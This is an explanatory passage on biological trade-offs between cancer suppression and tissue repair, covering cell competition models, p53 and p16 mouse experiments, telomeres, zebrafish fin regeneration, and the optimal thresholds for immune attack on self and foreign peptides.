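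Competition sets a floor under the share of vigorous cells, at about 63% when f0 is 0.0039. It can't set a floor for cooperation, because cheaters multiply exponentially once they appear. Without competition, cooperation would take about 69,000 units of time to fall by half. With competition, it takes about 4,050 units when f0 is 0.0039 and about 1,065 when f0 is 0.02.

In this example, too much competition is worse than too little. Halving the best strength leaves a vitality of about 0.33, while doubling it leaves about 0.14. At a strength of 0.01, the body is worse off than with no competition.

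### What moves the optimum

The best strength of competition depends on the rates of damage, the cost of cooperation and how long the body has to last. Changing one value at a time in the worked example gives:

| Change | Best f0 | Vitality at best f0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0039 | 0.49 |
| Vigour fails twice as often (μ_v = 0.002) | 0.0049 | 0.27 |
| Cooperation fails ten times as often (μ_c = 0.0001) | 0.0025 | 0.19 |
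| Cooperation costs twice as much (k = 0.6) | 0.0024 | 0.16 |
| The body must last twice as long (t = 6,000) | 0.0023 | 0.20 |

A body should allow more competition if its cells lose vigour more often, since there are more worn-out cells to remove. It should allow less if its cells lose cooperation more often, because each new cheater can found a growing lineage. It should also allow less if it lives longer, because cheaters have more time to multiply.

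As the cost of cooperation, k, rises, cheaters gain a larger advantage over healthy cells, and healthy cells lose some of their advantage over senescent ones. More competition always helps if k is zero, because cheaters then have no advantage, but any competition does more harm than good if k is high enough.

The tipping point is the value of k at which a very small f0 does as much harm as good. In the worked example, a little competition raises the share of vigorous cells by a proportion of about 2,050 × (1 − k) × f0 and lowers the share of cooperative cells by a proportion of about 45 × k × f0. The harm is larger once k exceeds about 0.98, where a healthy cell divides at only 2% of a cheater's rate. The tipping point is this high because, without competition, only 3% of cells lose cooperation by time 3,000, which leaves few cheaters for competition to multiply. If vigour and cooperation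 failed equally often, the tipping point would be k = 0.5.

Nelson and Masel found that making cells more resistant to cancer raised the best level of competition between them, while making them more resistant to senescence lowered it. Better control of cheating cells can therefore allow more competition.

Nobody has measured f0 or k for a whole body, so the worked figures illustrate the trade-off without estimating it for any animal. In the model, a cheater also does no harm beyond ceasing to contribute. A real tumour can kill while it is still a small fraction of the body, which would make the safe level of competition lower than the one the formulas give.

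A body might also do better by varying the level of competition over time. Wen, Cheong and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition*, simulated cells that alternated between competing and growing without competition. Alternating extended life and reduced cancer more than the best fixed level of competitive ability did. Michaels and Mahadevan suggest adjusting competition to the state of the body, reducing it when cheaters multiply and increasing it when senescent cells accumulate. Nelson and Masel had allowed for such adjustments but argued that they can only slow the body's decline.

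### Weak cells in growing embryos

Early development is a relatively safe time for cells to compete, because few cheaters have had time to arise. *Cancer as a disease of old age* describes the classic example, from the tissue that becomes a fruit fly's wing. Cells with only one working copy of certain ribosome genes are at a disadvantage. A fly develops fairly normally if all its cells have this defect, but if normal cells surround the defective ones, the normal cells recognise them, and the defective cells die and their neighbours absorb them.

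Competition between cells favours those that can grow better than their neighbours. Many mutations can make a cell lose, including ones that reduce the activity of MYC, a gene that promotes growth. Flies and mammals both eliminate cells with low MYC activity. In early mouse embryos, before most organs begin to form, natural differences in MYC activity are enough to start this process.

Two things limit competition between cells. Cells compete only with others nearby, and in the fly wing they do not kill across the boundaries between developmental compartments. The tissue also controls its overall size, so the winners stop expanding once they fill the space the losers leave.

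A cell with too much MYC activity can exploit cell competition, killing healthy neighbours and taking their place while the organ keeps its normal size and shape. If its lineage later acquires other mutations, it has already spread and has more room to form a tumour. But according to *Cancer as a disease of old age*, disrupting cell competition makes flies age prematurely, and strengthening it makes them live longer.

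Some experiments contradict the assumption that cheaters outcompete normal cells. Certain cells with cancer-promoting mutations form tumours when they have no normal cells to compete with, but normal neighbours eliminate them in both flies and mammals. Competition therefore removes some potential cheaters as well as weak cells. The double bind applies only to cheaters that can survive it, so Nelson and Masel's model may overstate the danger of competition in healthy tissue.

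Adult tissues provide less protection because their cells compete for decades. *The Field of Cell Competition Comes of Age* describes how stem cells in the small pits of the intestine, called crypts, compete until the descendants of a few dominate. A lineage can win by chance or because of a mutation, but the crypt's walls limit how far it can spread at first. In some other tissues, many mutant lineages grow side by side until one gains a mutation that lets it overrun the rest.

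### Fresh cells in the thymus

The thymus avoids the double bind for a time because its cells tend to lose vigour and cooperation together. Stem cells in the bone marrow supply it with new precursors of T cells, a type of immune cell. Precursors already dividing in the thymus deteriorate faster than the stem cells do, so they tend to be both weaker and more prone to cancer than new arrivals. Nelson and Masel point out that competition can then remove both kinds of defect at once.

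Competition in the thymus favours recently arrived cells, so a steady supply of newcomers limits how long any lineage can stay. In mice, resident cells without this competition can keep renewing themselves and eventually cause leukaemia. The supply of newcomers depends on the bone marrow, whose stem cells deteriorate or run out with age.

### Competition for better antibodies

The immune system goes further and deliberately creates variation among its cells. After an infection or vaccination, B cells, which make antibodies, gather in temporary structures called germinal centres in the lymph nodes and spleen. The contest there has three repeating steps:

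1. The B cells divide, and an enzyme called AID mutates their antibody genes at roughly a million times the normal rate.
2. Each cell uses its antibody to capture material from the invader and displays pieces of it to helper T cells.
3. Cells that capture more material receive more help and divide again, while cells that receive no help die.

After several rounds, the surviving B cells generally make antibodies that bind the invader much more tightly. In Nelson and Masel's model, a cell gains an advantage by contributing less to the body, but B cells gain one by contributing more, because helper T cells favor those with the best antibodies.

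Several limits contain the process. AID acts mainly on antibody genes, and B cells die unless they receive help from helper T cells, which are scarce. Most germinal centres shut down within weeks. The winning B cells either stop dividing and secrete antibodies or enter a resting state as memory cells. None of their mutations can reach an egg or sperm.

These limits sometimes fail. AID can damage genes outside its usual targets or break chromosomes. In Burkitt lymphoma, a rearranged chromosome puts MYC under the control of DNA that normally keeps antibody genes active. The B cell can then keep dividing regardless of how well its antibody works. Many other human lymphomas arise from B cells that have passed through a germinal centre. Mutation can also produce antibodies against the body's own tissues, so the immune system needs further checks on the B cells that win the competition.

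People born without working AID cannot generate this variation. Their B cells still multiply but cannot refine their antibodies by mutation, and the patients suffer repeated infections. Losing mutation alone would do less harm, because B cells also need AID to switch from one class of antibody to another.

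## Preventing tumours at the cost of repairing tissue

Helper T cells control B cells from outside, but other cells depend more on internal controls. Proteins called tumour suppressors stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it kill itself. This prevents cancer, but tissues also need cell division to replace the cells they lose. Experiments on tumour suppressors therefore test the kind of trade-off that the double bind describes for the whole body, but in particular tissues.

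### How damaged cells stop dividing

Four parts of this system matter most for the experiments below:

- p53 halts division or triggers cell death. A healthy cell contains little of it, because a protein called MDM2 keeps causing its destruction. DNA damage stabilises p53, which then switches on p21, a protein that stops division, or other genes that kill the cell.
- ARF responds to unusually strong growth signals. It binds to MDM2, which allows p53 to build up.
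- p16 blocks two enzymes that a cell needs before it can copy its DNA. Long exposure to p16 can make a cell senescent. One stretch of DNA, the *Ink4/Arf* locus, encodes both p16 and ARF.
- Telomeres are repeated DNA sequences that cap the chromosomes. They shorten as cells divide unless an enzyme called telomerase rebuilds them. A cell responds to a very short telomere as it would to broken DNA, by activating p53.

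More than half of human tumours have mutations in the p53 gene. Mice with no working copy develop tumours early and rarely live beyond ten months.

Stem cells are especially exposed to these controls because they must keep dividing for much of an animal's life. *Telomeres, stem cells, senescence, and cancer*, a review by Sharpless and DePinho, argues that the mechanisms that keep stem cells from becoming cancerous also limit how long those cells last. When a stem cell dies or becomes senescent, the remaining ones have more tissue to maintain.

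*Relationships between stem cell exhaustion, tumour suppression and ageing* (Ruzankina and Brown, 2007) describes an experiment that shows what happens when tissues lose many dividing cells at once. Researchers deleted ATR, a gene that cells need to copy DNA safely, from most cells of adult mice. Those cells soon disappeared, and the few cells that still had the gene refilled most of the tissues. The mice then rapidly developed grey hair, weak bones and a shrunken thymus, apparently because the remaining stem cells had become exhausted. The deletion may also have damaged the surroundings that stem cells depend on.

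### The antagonistic pleiotropy hypothesis

Antagonistic pleiotropy means that one gene is beneficial in one respect or at one age and harmful in another. The hypothesis is that tumour suppressors work this way, preventing cancer early in life but gradually reducing the body's ability to repair itself later. Selection can favour such a gene because few wild animals live long enough to experience the harm.

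Suppose an animal leaves ten young on average, and only 0.1 of these come from breeding in old age, which few animals reach. A gene that saves 2% of animals from a fatal tumour before they breed adds about 0.2 young to the average. If the gene also halves breeding in old age, it removes about 0.05. The gene spreads, even though it leaves every animal that reaches old age worse off.

If the hypothesis is right, strengthening a tumour suppressor will reduce cancer but impair repair in old age, and weakening it will do the reverse. A stronger suppressor that reduces cancer without later harm, or a weaker one that does not improve repair, would be evidence against it. A normal lifespan in a laboratory is not quite enough to rule out such harm, because caged mice rarely face injury, infection or competition for mates.

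### Mice with overactive p53

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis came from a laboratory accident. Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues (*p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes*, 2002) were trying to change one amino acid in the p53 protein, but in one cell line they deleted the first six of the gene's eleven coding sections and some neighbouring DNA. Mice with one copy of the shortened gene and one normal copy were unusually resistant to cancer.

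None of the 35 mutants developed a life-threatening tumour, though two had small ones in the lung. Over 45% of the 56 normal mice developed serious tumours. The mutants' earlier deaths do not fully explain the difference, because more than half of the normal mice's tumours appeared while many mutants were still alive.

Yet the mutants had a median lifespan of 96 weeks, 19% shorter than the 118 weeks of normal mice. They looked normal for the first year. By 18 months they were losing weight and had hunched spines, and at two years their livers, kidneys and spleens were 25–40% lighter than normal.

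Tyner and colleagues also tested repair. Small skin wounds closed equally fast in young mutant and normal mice, but more slowly in old mutants than in old normal mice. They then gave mice a drug that kills dividing blood-cell precursors. After 11 days, young mice and old normal mice had recovered their white blood cells, while old mutants had recovered fewer, and one of the six died. The mutants' protection from cancer and their poorer repair in old age fit the pattern that antagonistic pleiotropy predicts.

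The mutants aged faster in only some ways. Their hearts, lungs, brains and intestines looked normal for their age, and they did not go grey early or develop more cataracts.

The altered p53 may also not have caused the ageing, because the deletion removed one copy of 23 neighbouring genes, although Ruzankina and Brown think the altered p53 is the likelier explanation. Tyner and colleagues could not detect the shortened protein in the animals' tissues, but they showed that the cancer resistance depended on normal p53, since mice with the mutant copy and no normal copy were not resistant. The signs of ageing have also varied between colonies. *Survival of irradiated recipient mice after transplantation of bone marrow* shows mice from a later colony with plenty of fat and no hunched spine.

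In 2004, Maier and colleagues engineered a second line of mice to overproduce p44, a naturally occurring short form of p53. These mice resisted tumours but grew slowly, lost bone early and had a median lifespan of only 32 weeks, according to Ruzankina and Brown. The males were sterile before they were a year old. *p53 Isoforms in Cellular Senescence- and Ageing-Associated Biological and Physiological Functions* reports that the small size and early ageing do not appear in mice without full-length p53. But p44 also disrupts signalling by insulin-like growth factor, which affects growth and ageing throughout the body, so stopping damaged cells from dividing may not be the only cause of the early ageing.

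### Extra p53 under normal control

Mice can have more p53 without ageing early. In 2002, García-Cao and colleagues gave mice an extra copy of the intact p53 gene, together with the DNA that normally controls it, so the additional protein appeared mainly when cells were damaged. These "super p53" mice had fewer tumours than normal mice and aged at the usual rate. Mice with reduced MDM2 activity also had more p53 and fewer tumours, and did not age early.

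In *Delayed ageing through damage protection by the Arf/p53 pathway*, Matheu, Maraver and colleagues (2007) studied mice with an extra copy of p53 and an extra copy of the *Ink4/Arf* locus. Their median lifespan was 16% longer than that of normal mice, according to Lab Online's *Arf, Arf for super-p53*. The mice lived longer even when the researchers excluded animals with cancer, so preventing tumours explains only part of the gain. Matheu and colleagues suggest that moderate p53 activity protects cells from damage by reactive forms of oxygen.

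| Change in the mice | Control of the added activity | Cancer | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened p53 gene (Tyner and colleagues) | Abnormal | Much less | Median 19% shorter |
| Extra p44 | Abnormal | Less | Median 32 weeks |
| Extra copy of p53 | Normal | Less | Unchanged |
| Reduced MDM2 | Normal | Less | Unchanged |
| Extra p53 and *Ink4/Arf* | Normal | Less | Median 16% longer |
| Two extra copies of *Ink4/Arf* | Normal | Less | Longer, but males produce no sperm |

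Carrasco‐Garcia, Moreno and colleagues (2017), in *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer*, conclude from these comparisons that p53 speeds up ageing when constantly active and can slow ageing when normally regulated. The pattern holds across the lines and counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis, that any improvement in cancer protection must shorten life.

However, the difference between constant and regulated activity is partly an inference. Tyner and colleagues found that p53 levels in their mutants' kidneys were low before irradiation, as in normal mice. Their clearest sign of overactivity came from cultured tumour cells, in which adding the shortened gene to normal p53 made the switch for p21 about 2.3 times as active. In the mutants, p53 may therefore have responded excessively to damage instead of being constantly active.

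Mice in which researchers can turn p16 on and off provide a cleaner test. Carrasco‐Garcia and colleagues describe an experiment in which switching on extra p16 in young mice strongly reduced cell division in the intestine. The mice lost weight, their hair thinned and their spines curved. These changes reversed when the researchers switched the extra p16 off. The intestine had shown no detectable increase in a standard marker of senescence. Continuously suppressing cell division can evidently produce signs of ageing before it does permanent damage.

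The super p53 mice had fewer tumours but did not live longer. Slight harm to other tissues could have cancelled the benefit, or the mice could have died of other causes at about the same age. Males with two extra copies of *Ink4/Arf* were sterile, which shows that normal regulation does not prevent all harm. *Anti‐aging activity of the Ink4/Arf locus* found that even smaller increases impaired sperm production. In the wild, selection would eliminate a variant that made males sterile, however long they lived.

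Stronger tumour suppression can also make other means of renewing tissue safer. Mice with extra telomerase tend to develop tumours earlier. *Telomeres in cancer and ageing* describes mice with both extra telomerase and stronger tumour suppression. These mice first developed tumours at 145 weeks, compared with 110 in normal mice, and kept better coordination and thicker skin fat in old age. In Nelson and Masel's simulations, better resistance to cancer similarly allowed more competition among cells.

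### Old mice without p16

Adding a tumour suppressor shows what an excess can do, but researchers have to remove it to learn whether the normal amount already does harm. Levels of the tumour suppressor p16 rise with age in many tissues, and three studies published in 2006 tested whether mice without it would keep more of their ability to renew tissue.

Krishnamurthy, Ramsey and colleagues (2006), in *p16INK4a induces an age-dependent decline in islet regenerative potential*, studied the pancreatic islets, which contain the beta cells that make insulin. In young mice, beta cells with extra p16 divided at the low rate typical of older animals. In mice without p16, beta cells at about 60 weeks divided at rates comparable to those of 10-week-old mice, according to *Type 2 Diabetes and the Aging Pancreatic Beta Cell*. Division still declined with age in the mice without p16, so p16 was not the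 only cause of the decline.

Progenitor cells, which produce new neurons, normally become scarcer with age in part of the mouse forebrain. Molofsky, Slutsky and colleagues found that the decline was smaller in mice without p16. But as *Stem cell exhaustion in aging* points out, losing p16 made no significant difference in the dentate gyrus, another region that produces neurons, or in the nerves of the gut. In a later experiment, removing p16 activated stem cells in the dentate gyrus only when the mice also exercised. Exercise did not activate them in mice with normal p16.

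The third study found that old blood stem cells without p16 divided more and rebuilt the blood better after a transplant. All three results fit antagonistic pleiotropy, especially since mice without p16 have a higher risk of several cancers. They also show that normally regulated suppression can limit repair. The lack of an effect in some tissues means p16 cannot explain ageing in general.

Beta cells that have stopped dividing may also work better, although the islet loses some of its ability to replace cells. *p16Ink4a-induced senescence of pancreatic beta cells enhances insulin secretion* (2016) found that activating p16 in beta cells made them release more insulin in response to glucose, which improved blood sugar control in diabetic mice.

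### A common human variant of p53

People differ in their p53 protein, which has either arginine or proline at position 72. The proline form is weaker at activating some of the genes that kill damaged cells. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *A polymorphism in the tumor suppressor p53 affects aging and longevity*, replaced the mouse p53 gene with one or the other human version in two strains of mice.

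| Result | Strain 129SVsl: arginine | Strain 129SVsl: proline | Strain C57BL/6J: arginine | Strain C57BL/6J: proline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median lifespan (days) | 697 | 759 | 481 | 495.5 |
| Deaths from tumours | 16.3% | 18.3% | 32.9% | 35% |
| Median age at death from tumours (days) | 774 | 756 | 566 | 411 |

Mice with the weaker form lived 9% longer in one strain and 3% longer in the other. They were only slightly more likely to die of tumours, but tumours killed them at a younger age, particularly in the second strain. At 18 months their bones were denser and their skin healed faster. Their blood stem cells were also better at rebuilding the blood of irradiated mice. In the second strain, donors with the weaker form supplied about 74% of the recipients' lymphocytes, compared with about 56% for donors with the other form.

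This evidence is useful because the variant is natural and the cells regulate it normally. It suggests that a modest difference in p53 can affect repair. But the lifespan benefit was small in the second strain, and Zhao and colleagues used one-tailed tests for most of the ageing measures, which makes it easier to find a difference in the expected direction. The mice with the weaker form also had slightly more p21, so their p53 was not weaker in every respect.

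Human studies of the same variant are suggestive. Among 1,226 people aged 85 or older, those with two copies of the proline form had 41% better survival, despite a 2.5-fold higher death rate from cancer. A Danish study of 9,219 adults also linked the proline form to better survival. But researchers disagree about whether the variant affects cancer risk in the general population.

They also disagree about how to interpret the longer lives. Zhao and colleagues treat them as a benefit of weaker p53. Carrasco‐Garcia and colleagues emphasise that the proline form is better at halting division than at killing cells, and cite the same association as evidence that p53 does not promote ageing in people. Both interpretations are possible because the variant changes both the strength of p53 and the balance between halting division and killing cells.

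Zhao and colleagues cite more direct but limited evidence, a report of one patient with several signs of premature ageing and an inherited mutation that disables MDM2. The mutation increased p53 activity, which may have caused the premature ageing.

### Short and long telomeres

Telomeres provide clearer human evidence of a trade-off. People with dyskeratosis congenita inherit mutations that prevent their cells from maintaining telomeres properly. Their bone marrow often fails to make enough blood cells, and some develop scarred lungs or liver disease. People with certain inherited mutations in *POT1*, a gene that normally limits telomere lengthening, can have unusually long telomeres. They have a higher risk of melanoma and several other tumours, and mutant lineages of their blood cells can expand over many years.

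Common genetic variants show the same trade-off. Those associated with longer telomeres tend to raise the risk of several cancers and lower the risk of some degenerative diseases, including scarring of the lungs. Differences in lifestyle are less likely to distort these comparisons than comparisons of measured telomere length, because people inherit the variants at conception.

Short telomeres do not prevent cancer altogether. People with dyskeratosis congenita have high rates of leukaemia and cancers of the mouth and throat. One likely reason is that mutant cells that have escaped the limit on division face less competition in depleted tissue. Very short telomeres can also make chromosomes fuse and break, which produces more mutations.

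Mouse experiments show that much of the damage comes from the body's response to short telomeres. Mice have long telomeres, so problems appear only after several generations without telomerase. The animals then make too few blood cells and sperm, and the lining of their intestines wastes away. Ruzankina and Brown describe an experiment in which removing p21 from such mice largely restored blood production and the intestinal lining, although the telomeres remained short and the DNA damage persisted. At least in these tissues, the immediate cause of the decline was the halt in cell division.

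But removing the response does not always help. *Accelerated ageing in mice deficient in Zmpste24 protease* found that deleting p53 partly reversed early ageing caused by a defect in the structure of the cell nucleus. However, Carrasco‐Garcia and colleagues cite other mice, with faulty telomeres or DNA repair, that deteriorated further without p53. The result probably depends on whether the damaged cells can still do useful work if they survive.

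### Human ARF in zebrafish

Zebrafish can regrow an amputated fin. Cells near the cut form a blastema, a mass of rapidly dividing cells that develops into the missing tissue. Zebrafish have p53 but no ARF, which appears in birds and mammals. In *The human ARF tumor suppressor senses blastema activity*, Hesse, Kouklis and colleagues (2015) added human ARF to zebrafish to test whether it would interfere with regeneration.

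They first attached the DNA switch for human ARF to a gene for a fluorescent protein. The switch stayed off in embryos, uninjured fins and ordinary cuts, but it turned on in the blastema and was most active two days after amputation. Growth signals were much stronger in the blastema than in embryos.

When the switch controlled ARF itself, the fish grew normally, but after amputation their new fins were 44% shorter than normal at six days in one line and 55% shorter in another. The fins were still defective after a month. In a related experiment that used heat to switch on ARF, the effect disappeared in fish with defective p53. *Human ARF Specifically Inhibits Epimorphic Regeneration in the Zebrafish Heart* reports a similar effect in the heart.

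ARF stayed inactive until strong growth signals triggered it, so the cost did not come from constant suppression. ARF then stopped useful growth because the blastema resembled a tumour. Regrowth was a false positive, a harmless case that set off the defence. Hesse and colleagues did not measure whether ARF protected the fish from cancer, so the experiment demonstrates only the cost.

It also does not show that humans would regrow limbs without ARF. Frogs appear to lack ARF too, yet adult frogs usually regrow only a spike of cartilage in place of a leg. Mice without p21 can repair holes in their ears somewhat better than normal mice, but an ear is much simpler than a limb.

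Salamanders show that extensive regeneration need not cause frequent cancer. They can regrow whole limbs, yet biologists have reported few tumours in them. In some experiments, chemicals that cause cancer in mammals made newts grow extra limbs instead. Salamanders' cancer rate is uncertain because few researchers have followed large numbers of them into old age, but they seem able to control rapid growth. Their p53 activity falls as they form a blastema, the mass of cells that grows into the new limb, and rises again as those cells mature. Normal regrowth requires both changes.

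### When temporary suppression helps repair

Senescent cells can contribute to healing as well as ageing. In mouse skin, they appear within days of a wound and release a growth factor that helps the wound close. Removing these cells slows healing. The benefit depends on the cells being temporary, because those that persist promote inflammation and, according to *Two faces of p53* (2007), can promote cancer. Carrasco‐Garcia and colleagues cite experiments in which clearing cells with high p16 reduced signs of ageing in mice.

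Most of the severe ageing in these experiments therefore seems to come from suppression that is too strong or lasts too long. Extra p53 can prevent tumours without shortening life if cells produce it at the right times. But even well-regulated suppression impairs tissue repair to some extent, as the old mice without p16 and the zebrafish with ARF show. Salamanders seem to limit this impairment by changing the strength of suppression during regrowth, which they can do because an injury signals when cells will need to divide rapidly. Old, uninjured tissue has no comparable signal for adjusting its tumour suppressors.

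## Why no immune threshold avoids both kinds of error

The immune system receives overlapping signals from infected and healthy cells, much as ARF does from tumours and regrowing zebrafish fins. It therefore misses more threats if its threshold for attack is higher, and harms more healthy tissue if the threshold is lower.

### How T cells recognise their targets

Cells continually cut up some of their own proteins. Carriers called MHC molecules display the fragments, usually nine amino acids long, on the cell's surface. Each killer T cell carries many copies of a single receptor. If the receptor binds a displayed fragment strongly enough, the T cell can kill the cell that displays it. De Boer, Kesmir and colleagues (2024), in *Is the exquisite specificity of lymphocytes generated by thymic selection*, estimate that human proteins contain about 10 million different fragments of nine amino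 acids, and that any one type of MHC molecule can display about 100,000 of them.

Foreign protein fragments are hard for T cells to detect because the body's own fragments greatly outnumber them. According to *Rare event simulation for T-cell activation* (2009), a cell that presents fragments to T cells displays a thousand or more kinds from the body itself and at most a few foreign ones. T cells also can't rely on a fixed chemical difference to identify the foreign fragments, because microbes would quickly evolve to imitate whatever marked the body's own.

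Developing T cells build their receptors by shuffling gene segments at random, so many receptors bind fragments of the body's own proteins. The thymus tests the cells in two ways. Positive selection keeps those whose receptors can bind MHC molecules at all. In negative selection, thymus cells display fragments of the body's proteins, and T cells that bind them strongly die or become regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. Only about 5% of developing cells survive both tests.

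Many self-reactive cells escape negative selection, which biologists long regarded as highly efficient. *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* cites one group's estimate that up to 4% of the killer T cells outside the thymus are specific for fragments of the body's own proteins.

### The best threshold for attack

Suppose a defence receives a signal x from everything it encounters, and a proportion p of these encounters are threats. Attacking something harmless does an amount of harm C_FP, and sparing a threat does an amount C_FN. The signal has probability density f_T(x) for threats and f_S(x) for harmless parts of the body.

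Sparing everything that gives the signal x has an expected cost proportional to p × f_T(x) × C_FN. Attacking all of it has an expected cost proportional to (1 − p) × f_S(x) × C_FP. Attack is the cheaper choice when:

f_T(x) / f_S(x) > (1 − p)C_FP / (pC_FN)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a threat is than the body to produce the signal. The right side is the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative, with each harm weighted by how often that error could occur.

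For example, suppose signals from the body follow a normal distribution around 0, signals from threats follow one around 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is then e^(2x − 2). If threats make up 1% of encounters and a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right side is 0.99 / (0.01 × 99), or 1. The best threshold is therefore x = 1, halfway between the two averages.

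At this threshold, the defence catches 84% of threats and attacks 16% of harmless cases. In 10,000 encounters, it catches 84 of the 100 threats but also attacks about 1,570 of the 9,900 harmless cases, so only about 5% of its alarms are real. Because the base rate (the proportion of encounters that are threats) is only 1%, even a modest error rate among harmless cases produces far more false alarms than real ones.

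Changing one value at a time moves the best threshold:

| Case | Best threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 84% | 16% | 5% |
| A miss costs ten times more | −0.15 | 98% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Threats are ten times rarer | 2.16 | 44% | 1.6% | 2.7% |

The best defence attacks more than half of the harmless things it meets when missed threats do more harm, and lets more than half of threats through when threats are rarer. No defence using these signals could do better in either case. Because the signal distributions for threats and harmless things overlap everywhere, a defence can avoid one kind of error completely only by always attacking or never attacking.

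### The smoke detector principle

Defences that do little harm themselves but protect against serious dangers should produce many false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies this idea to responses such as pain, cough, vomiting and panic. A response that gives complete protection is worth making whenever the probability of danger exceeds the harm from the response divided by the harm from the danger. If someone hears a noise that might be a lion, fleeing uses 100 calories, while an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Fleeing is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%.

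These costs match those in the original example above. Failing to flee from a real lion costs 9,900 calories more than fleeing, which is 99 times the cost of a needless run. For noises exactly at the threshold, 99% of responses will therefore be false alarms. Nesse applies this figure to all responses, but louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. In the worked example, a signal at the threshold has a 1% chance of coming from a threat, while 5% of all alarms are real.

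Frequent false alarms therefore don't by themselves show that a defence works badly. But the principle applies only when the response does little harm, and an immune attack on healthy tissue can do a great deal. It is also hard to tell whether a strong response is excessive. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* notes that drugs that modify the immune response in sepsis and severe viral infections have mostly failed or done harm, apart from corticosteroids in adults with severe COVID-19. Harmful overreactions may be less common than doctors once supposed.

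### How evolution should set the threshold

In 2017, Metcalf, Tate and Graham modelled which immune threshold natural selection should favour. As expected, the best sensitivity rises with the danger of infection and falls with the danger of self-attack. Less intuitively, the model predicts that longer-lived animals should have less sensitive immune systems, other things being equal, according to the abstract reprinted by The Evolution and Medicine Review. Sensitivity should also fall late in life for reasons besides the deterioration of the immune system, so some of the weaker detection in old animals may be an adaptation.

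Metcalf and Graham (2018), in *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences*, give the equations in a later version of the model. Sensitivity s_e depends on specificity s_p:

s_e = 1 − e^(−γ(1 − s_p))

A larger γ means that the immune system can distinguish threats from the body more easily. The specificity that gives an animal the best chance of surviving is:

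s_p = 1 + (1/γ) ln[(1 − i)μ_i / (γi(μ_d − μ_id))]

- i is the probability of being infected.
- μ_i is the added risk of death from an immune response when there is no infection.
- μ_d is the added risk from an infection that the immune system misses.
- μ_id is the added risk from the immune response during a real infection.

Apart from γ, the expression in square brackets is the same ratio of expected costs as in the rule for the best threshold. When μ_i is 0.1, μ_d is 0.3, μ_id is 0.01 and γ is 4, a 20% chance of infection gives a best sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 73%. Raising the chance of infection to 60% increases the best sensitivity to 94% and lowers specificity to 29%.

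Lifespan does not appear in the formula and matters only when risks change with age. For instance, if most infections occur in youth, a longer life adds years in which a sensitive immune system can attack the body but has few infections to detect.

The predictions about lifespan therefore depend on how infection risk changes with age. In *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history*, Downie, Mayer and colleagues (2021) applied the model to data on 129 species of vertebrates and their close relatives. Species that matured later did best with higher sensitivity if infection risk dropped at maturity, and with lower sensitivity if it rose. If the risk was the same at every age, no feature of the life history affected which sensitivity was best.

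Even the expected link between deadlier infections and higher sensitivity can reverse. The 2017 model treats the risk of infection as fixed, but a parasite that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. Aldakak, Rühli and colleagues added this feedback in *The Evolution of Immune Sensitivity under Immunopathological and Autoimmune Costs* (2020). When the cost of sensitivity was autoimmunity, which can harm a host throughout its life, deadlier parasites could favour lower sensitivity because each host was less likely to catch them. When the cost was immune damage during infection, deadlier parasites still favoured higher sensitivity.

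### Self and foreign fragments look almost the same

Human and pathogen protein fragments overlap far more than the signals in the worked example. In *How different are self and nonself?*, Mayer, Russo and colleagues (2022) built statistical models of fragments nine amino acids long from human proteins and from those of various pathogens. The models matched how often each amino acid occurs and which ones tend to occur together. On average, one fragment from a human virus provided only about 0.2 bits of evidence about its origin, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, compared with about 2.9 bits for a threat in the worked example.

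Therefore, no general rule about what foreign fragments look like can work well. Suppose the body's own fragments are ten times as common as foreign ones, and a classifier is so strict that it catches only the most unusual 1 in 1,000 foreign fragments. Mayer and colleagues found that about half of the fragments it flags would still be the body's own.

T cells can tell the body's own protein fragments from foreign ones because the body's own fragments form a fixed list. There are about 500 billion possible fragments nine amino acids long, and human proteins contain only about 10 million of them. A T cell population that avoided exactly those could attack almost everything else. In machine learning, memorising examples instead of finding a general pattern is usually a mistake, called overfitting, but almost no general pattern separates the body's own fragments from foreign ones.

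However, slightly more than 1 in 1,000 viral fragments are identical to a human one, and more than 1 in 100 differ from one by a single amino acid. A virus with 10,000 amino acids would therefore have about ten fragments identical to human ones, which T cells could not attack without also attacking the body.

Foreign fragments are most common in the same regions of sequence space as human ones, so a receptor for a sequence slightly different from a human fragment is more likely to encounter a foreign fragment than a receptor for a sequence unlike anything in the body. The 2022 preprint of *How Different are Self and Nonself?* predicted the greatest sensitivity to fragments one substitution away from self. The published version (Tiffeau-Mayer, Levine and colleagues, 2026) widened this to one or two substitutions.

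Data on immune responses fit the prediction. Foreign fragments in a large public database were more likely than others to provoke a response if they were one or two substitutions from a human fragment, and less likely if they were three or more away. T cells can also respond strongly to mutated tumour proteins that differ from the normal version by one amino acid. The database is imperfect evidence because it contains only the fragments that researchers chose to test.

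Targeting near-self fragments may also stop microbes from evolving to resemble their hosts. A comment in The Evolution and Medicine Review points out that this resemblance usually evolves one mutation at a time. If each mutation towards the host's own sequences provokes a stronger immune response, selection acts against the intermediate forms.

### How broadly a receptor should bind

A receptor that binds more kinds of fragment can recognise more threats, but it is also more likely to bind one of the body's own fragments, in which case its T cell is eliminated. De Boer and colleagues calculate the best compromise. If a receptor binds any given fragment with probability b, and its T cell must tolerate S of the body's fragments, the cell survives this negative selection with probability of about e^(−bS). The number of surviving cell types that can respond to a particular foreign fragment is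 then proportional to be^(−bS), which is largest when b = 1/S.

With 100,000 fragments to tolerate, the best value of b is 1 in 100,000, and about 37% of receptors survive. If each receptor bound ten times as many fragments, the number of cell types able to respond would fall about 800-fold, because almost none would survive. If each bound a tenth as many, the number would fall only about fourfold.

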